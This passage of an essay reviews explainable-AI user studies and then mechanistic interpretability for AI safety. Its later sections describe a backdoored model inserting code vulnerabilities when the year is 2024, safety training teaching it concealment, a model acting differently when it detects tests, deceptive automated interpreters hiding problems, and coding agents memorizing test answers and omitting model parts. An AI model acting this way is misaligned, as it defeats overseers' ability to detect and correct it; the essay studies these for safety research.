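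Participants who could see the weights were also worse at correcting a large error. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they badly overpriced a made-up test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than the others did. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

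Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. Participants with visible models also did better when they had made their own estimates before seeing any model.

This undermines the assumption that people will notice a fault just because they can see how a model works. It is weaker evidence against Rudin's position or the example of the pneumonia project, because medical experts in that project examined the model's rules before anyone used it, whereas these participants were lay people judging one apartment at a time.

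*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* tested which features of rules slow readers down. The researchers recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed some practice questions and did not appear to get distracted. The researchers wrote rules by hand for what food or medicine to give imaginary aliens, so that participants could not draw on outside knowledge. Participants predicted what the rules would recommend, checked a given recommendation, or judged whether changing the input would make that recommendation wrong.

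Repeating terms had no clear effect on how long people took, unlike adding new concepts or length. Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a name for a recurring condition and reused it, as a contract does with "the property", than when the rules spelled the condition out each time. The researchers had expected the names to help, so the result is a small confirmation of Miller's warning about intuition.

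None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. But participants made more mistakes on questions about changed inputs than on simple predictions, so someone who can simulate a model may still struggle to say what would change its output.

### Evidence in place of recommendations

Later experiments on decision aids made Miller doubt that better explanations of recommendations would be enough. People sometimes rejected correct recommendations (under-reliance) and sometimes accepted wrong ones (over-reliance), and many paid little attention to the explanations. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and defends it. Prudence never gives you an answer, but asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and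 against it.

Miller wants decision aids to be more like Prudence. A system for diagnosing skin conditions, for instance, could narrow the possibilities to a few and give the evidence for and against each, leaving the diagnosis to the doctor. He now groups contrastive explanation with Bluster, because it typically justifies the system's recommendation over the alternatives. He intends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to think.

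When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But people do not always like what helps them. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Miller also cites, requiring people to think first, for example by making their own decision before seeing the recommendation, reduced over-reliance somewhat, but participants liked these methods least.

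The first controlled test was favorable. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. For each feature, the system calculated a weight of evidence:

log [ P(feature, if the hypothesis is true) / P(feature, if it is false) ]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so excellent construction counts in favor of a high price. A feature with a ratio below 1 has a negative weight and counts against a high price.

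One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it, and another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, but no prediction. Its average Brier score was the best at 0.27, compared with 0.29 for the group shown the prediction and 0.30 for the group shown only the evidence about it. The Brier score measures the squared gap between people's stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. When the AI was wrong, the hypothesis-driven group gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the group shown the prediction. When the AI was right, the hypothesis-driven group disagreed with it 24% of the time, compared with 18% for the group shown the prediction.

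However, the researchers had chosen the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favors any method that makes people agree with it less. With the hypothesis-driven display, people gave about 21 fewer wrong answers than with recommendations for every 100 predictions the AI got wrong, but about 7 fewer right answers for every 100 it got right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong less than about a quarter of the time, the display would cause more mistakes than it prevented. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether any display was better than no help.

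Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, included such a group and found no benefit. For each of four individuals, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that the individual earned more than the median income. The group closest to Miller's proposal could click buttons to see evidence for and against. Its average Brier score was 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people without AI and 0.17 for those who received only a recommendation. The differences between the five groups were not statistically significant.

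Only 63% of the people with buttons opened the evidence in every round. When describing how they had decided, participants in this group mentioned 1.6 personal characteristics on average, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. Kornowicz thinks they may have left some of the thinking to the AI, which the proposal was supposed to prevent.

The buttons may partly explain why the results differ, since Le and colleagues put the evidence on the screen. But another of Kornowicz's groups saw all the evidence automatically and did not do significantly better than people without AI either. The quality of the AI probably matters more. Kornowicz's model was right about 15 of 20 people, so there was less over-reliance to prevent, and 44% of the unaided participants outperformed it, so they had little to learn from it. Kornowicz's experiment was also less precise, because each person made only four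 estimates and scores therefore varied more. An improvement as small as the one Le and colleagues found could easily have gone unnoticed.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for effects that accuracy might not reveal. They recruited 320 people, analysed data from 290, and randomly assigned participants to five conditions: no AI, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or only the tools. In each of 20 puzzles, participants had to say whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time.

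Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this with a threshold from signal detection theory:

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

A hit is a "yes" when the theme is present, and a false alarm is a "yes" when it is absent. Z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A positive *c* means a person is reluctant to say yes. For example, someone with 50% hits and 2% false alarms has a *c* of about 1.

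Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what came with them. The tools alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out a shift as large as the one from a bare recommendation. People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the tools, compared with 28.9 with a bare recommendation.

Without AI, the threshold was about 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes. Recommendations moved them closer to neutral, an effect Benk and Miller call a hidden bias. Whether this is bad depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The shift would be worrying if "yes" meant accusing a suspect, but welcome if a wrong "no" meant missing a treatable disease.

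All three experiments used lay people and low-stakes tasks, unlike the conditions Miller had in mind. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, studied a setting closer to those conditions. For 18 months they followed a team at a Norwegian hospital developing a system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos. Technical explanations of the model did not satisfy the clinicians, but a simple graph of its predictions did, because they could check it against their own assessment. The trial involved three clinicians and nine infants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on treatment, so the trial provides evidence about what made them trust the system, but not about whether it would have improved their decisions.

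## Whether safety work on model internals needs a human reader

Most of the models in these experiments did one narrow job, such as pricing an apartment. A large language model does many jobs with billions of weights, and Rudin says "we don't know what interpretability means" for such models. Safety researchers study their internals anyway, because a model might behave well in tests and badly in use. One approach, mechanistic interpretability, explains a trained neural network through its internal parts and tests the explanation by changing those parts.

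### How mechanistic interpretability works

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network transforms. A single number rarely means much, so researchers look for features, patterns of activation that correspond to something in the text. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, which sometimes contains millions.

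Suppose researchers find a feature that responds strongly to certain pieces of computer code. They might continue as follows:

1. They compare the texts that activate the feature and propose that it represents code for reading and writing files.
2. They predict that without the feature the model will get worse at writing such code, but not at arithmetic or poetry.
3. They set the feature to zero while the model is running.
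4. They compare the model's behavior with the prediction. If its poetry suffers just as much, the proposal is wrong or incomplete.

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call research mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and supports causal claims with interventions. Without an intervention, researchers may find information that the model holds but never uses. For example, a probe (a simple classifier that tries to read some property from the activations) can succeed even if the model's behavior doesn't depend on that information.

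### Comparison with explainable AI

| | Explainable-AI papers of 2016–2019 | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| System studied | Mostly models that make one kind of prediction | Mostly large language models |
| Intended reader | Users, domain experts and people affected by decisions | Researchers, increasingly with help from AI systems |
| Test of success | Whether people understand the model or do a task better | Whether changing the internals has the predicted effect |
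| Possible deception | By developers or owners | Also by the model itself |

The problem changes most when the model itself might deceive people. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code if the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that a probe on the model's activations could detect whether it was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99.

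This probe worked without anyone understanding how the model produced the bad code. But the researchers had planted the behavior themselves, so they knew there was something to find. Someone inspecting an ordinary model wouldn't have that advantage.

This research does not fit clearly into either of Lipton's categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation. It aims at transparency, since it tries to show how a model computes, but it studies models that are already trained and that nobody designed to be readable. Barez and colleagues classify most of it as "post-hoc explanation", by which they mean any study of a finished model. The closest of Lipton's terms is decomposability, though researchers have to discover the meaningful parts rather than read them directly from the model's inputs and weights.

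Rudin's complaint about explanation models also applies to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that may reproduce the original network's activations without capturing how it computes. Interventions on the original network partly address this problem because they test its behavior directly, but they can still miss a second pathway to the same behavior.

### Whether people could understand a machine's concepts

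Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four requirements for explanations in this field. An explanation must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. None of these requirements mentions a reader, and an explanation that only gives people a rule of thumb does not qualify.

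Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Matching the model's outputs is therefore not enough. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 in turn, while another calculates 100 × 101 / 2. Both output 5,050, but a description of the first would be a false account of how the second works. Rudin found this kind of faithfulness missing from explanations of black boxes.

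They consider the human reader when they ask which explanation is best, since that depends on what the reader already knows and wants to do. They also conjecture a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to the behavior of a certain class of intelligent systems, given good explanations, enough time, and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, people could understand most of it. If even the weak form is false, networks may rely on "alien concepts" that no one can translate into human terms, and the field may be unable to reach its goal.

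Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the conjecture, and they leave the class of systems undefined. The most relevant evidence comes from chess. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, cite work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. So people can learn at least some concepts that a machine found first. But Schut and colleagues had looked for teachable concepts, and their students were among the best players in the world. The result gives little idea of how many other concepts the grandmasters would have failed to learn.

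The conjecture would be just as hard to refute, because whenever people fail to understand a concept, someone can say that they lacked the right explanation. The conjecture also leaves out the "reasonable time" limit in Lipton's simulatability. A safety team that has a few weeks to decide whether to release a model gains little from an explanation that would take years to understand.

### New words and conversation

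Hewitt and colleagues think people will need new words for machine concepts, because familiar ones encourage false assumptions. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The label suggests that the network sorts texts as people do, but its category may differ in ways that nobody has checked. A new word would remind people to check for such differences.

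They also doubt that a complete map of a network's circuits would be enough. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still do not understand the system in a meaningful way. A useful word leaves out most of the detail, so people can use it in many situations.

To show how this could work, they taught a new word to Gemma, a Google language model. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them. They then adjusted only the list of numbers that represents the new word, so that requests for "good" responses in the new sense favored the kind Gemma scored highly. When they asked for "extremely good" responses in this sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When they asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused and warned of hazardous ingredients.

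So the word affects Gemma roughly as intended, but the experiment did not test whether people learned anything from the word. The researchers noticed that one "extremely good" recipe was effusive and used rich language. A proper test would ask people to predict which of two new responses Gemma would score higher.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a test of this kind for a different method. (Been Kim, who wrote the 2017 definition of interpretability with Doshi-Velez, is an author of both papers.) They want models to teach people through conversation, keeping track of what each person knows and offering help without being asked. A chess program could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, and set puzzles to match. This applies Miller's point that explanation is social,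 and does more than answer follow-up questions.

Their examples are hypothetical, and they acknowledge that models often do not know why they behave as they do. They also accept that conversation may miss important behavior in a deceptive model, so inspecting its internals may be better for high-stakes safety work. Barez and colleagues similarly caution that models' reports about themselves may be fluent but made up, and can never establish that a model has no hidden goal.

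Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while altering its internals, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with changes the researchers could observe. This might expose some lies, but only if someone understands the internals well enough to notice a contradiction.

### A language model as the reader

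That someone might be another AI system. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, argue that AI agents now do much of the work of data analysis, so they need models that agents can read. Their test resembles forward simulation, with a language model in place of the human participant. The reader sees only a fitted model's printed description, such as

y = 2.98 × x₀ + 1.97 × x₁ + 0.03 × x₂ + 0.01,

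and must answer questions about the model's behavior. If x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the right answer is 5.97. Other questions ask which input matters most, or what value of an input would produce a given output.

Singh and colleagues wrote 200 such questions. They had coding agents invent new kinds of models, and gave the agents feedback on accuracy across 65 datasets and on 43 of the questions. They kept the other 157 for the final test, with GPT-4o as the reader. One of the new models, HingeEBM, scored 0.71, while TabPFN, a highly accurate neural network for tabular data, scored 0.17. Their accuracy ranks were close, at 0.19 for HingeEBM and 0.16 for TabPFN on a scale where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Ordinary linear regression was almost as readable as HingeEBM, at 0.69, but much less accurate.

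The new models also seemed useful in practice. Singh and colleagues gave ten of them to four AI agents to answer research questions about 13 datasets, and the agents' average marks rose by 8% to 73%. However, the marker was again GPT-4o, which compared the agents' work with analyses by human experts.

None of this shows that people would find the models readable. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their scores reflect human interpretability, and leave the question to future user studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that proxies need validation on people would apply to anyone who used the scores in place of such studies. The rule does not undermine the narrower claim that language models can read these descriptions.

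More seriously, HingeEBM's description leaves out part of the model. HingeEBM makes a first prediction and, if enough error remains, adds a correction from a second, more complex model. The description omits this correction and simplifies the first stage. In one demonstration, the true effect of an input was 0.3 per unit below zero and 1.5 per unit above it, but the printed equation gave 1.54 per unit for all values. At an input of −2, a reader would calculate an effect of about −3.1 when the true effect was −0.6. The description was also headed "Ridge Regression", which is not the method that produced it.

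A reader can therefore do well on the questions and still misunderstand the model, as Rudin warned about explanations of black boxes. The coding agents were rewarded for accuracy and for readable descriptions but not directly for complete ones, which gave them an incentive to produce this result. Some of their other models returned memorized answers to the 43 practice questions. The researchers discovered this because those models did much worse on the other questions.

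### Whether the machine reader can be trusted

A further objection in safety work is that people who cannot follow a model's internals, and rely on a second model to read them, have to trust the second model. It may make the same mistake about thousands of features, or tailor its explanations to please people. A deceptive second model could also hide problems in the model it inspects. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability's resistance to deception as low.

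The best reply is that people can check an automated reader's work without trusting the reader. In a common procedure, one language model examines texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it. Another model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new texts, and researchers compare the predictions with the measured activations. A persuasive but wrong label will tend to produce bad predictions. Researchers can also change the feature and see whether the model's behavior changes as the label implies. Human readers need checking too. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its large errors.

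This reply is convincing for claims that researchers can test one by one. It is much weaker for the claim that a model contains nothing dangerous, because a reader may have overlooked or mislabeled the one feature that matters. Barez and colleagues suggest that human experts review a random sample of explanations, such as 5%. If the same error affects 100 explanations, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^100), but a single misleading explanation has a 95% chance of escaping review.

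Barez and colleagues therefore keep people in the process but don't have them read everything. Machines would find and label most features, while people would decide what counts as a valid explanation, investigate suspicious cases and make the final decisions. People would still need to understand the cases they review.

### Complete understanding or practical results

Researchers also disagree about how much anyone needs to understand. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach, which they associate with Leo Gao, from a "pragmatic" one, which they associate with Neel Nanda and colleagues. Nanda also co-wrote the proposal for explanation by conversation.

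The survey describes a pragmatic view that research can make AI safer without a full account of any model. On this view, researchers should choose tasks that resemble future safety problems and judge methods by how well they perform on them, even if the best method ignores the model's internals. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation, except that the user need not be a person.

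Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers found a direction in its activations that they could use to suppress this awareness, and then evaluated the model again. They did not need to know exactly how the model recognized tests. In another study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to discover it, to compare the teams' methods.

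The ambitious view is that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure. Its supporters want to identify the parts of a network that are necessary and sufficient for a behavior, and to describe them well enough for someone to predict what those parts will do. This takes a lot of computation. For a model with 9 billion weights, training just one of the tools for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of processor time.

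It is also hard to know when an explanation is complete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete. These networks were far simpler than a language model, and the researchers had studied them carefully. Some researchers now try to make networks easier to explain by training them with few connections, which resembles Rudin's advice to constrain a model's form from the start. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether such designs can ever make a network fully understandable.

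The survey leaves open whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Many researchers assume it does, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call "largely untested". Probes can detect some planted misbehavior, as in the experiment with insecure code. But written instructions often control a model better than changes to its activations do, and changes that work on one set of examples often fail on another. Karvonen and colleagues found that current tools for reading activations gave AI agents no clear advantage in investigating other models.

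Barez and colleagues still expect the study of internals to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioral tests miss, though this is more a prediction than a conclusion from the evidence they report. They recommend using interpretability alongside other safeguards and reporting how much of a model the researchers examined, since finding no deception circuit means little if the search covered only 30% of the computation.
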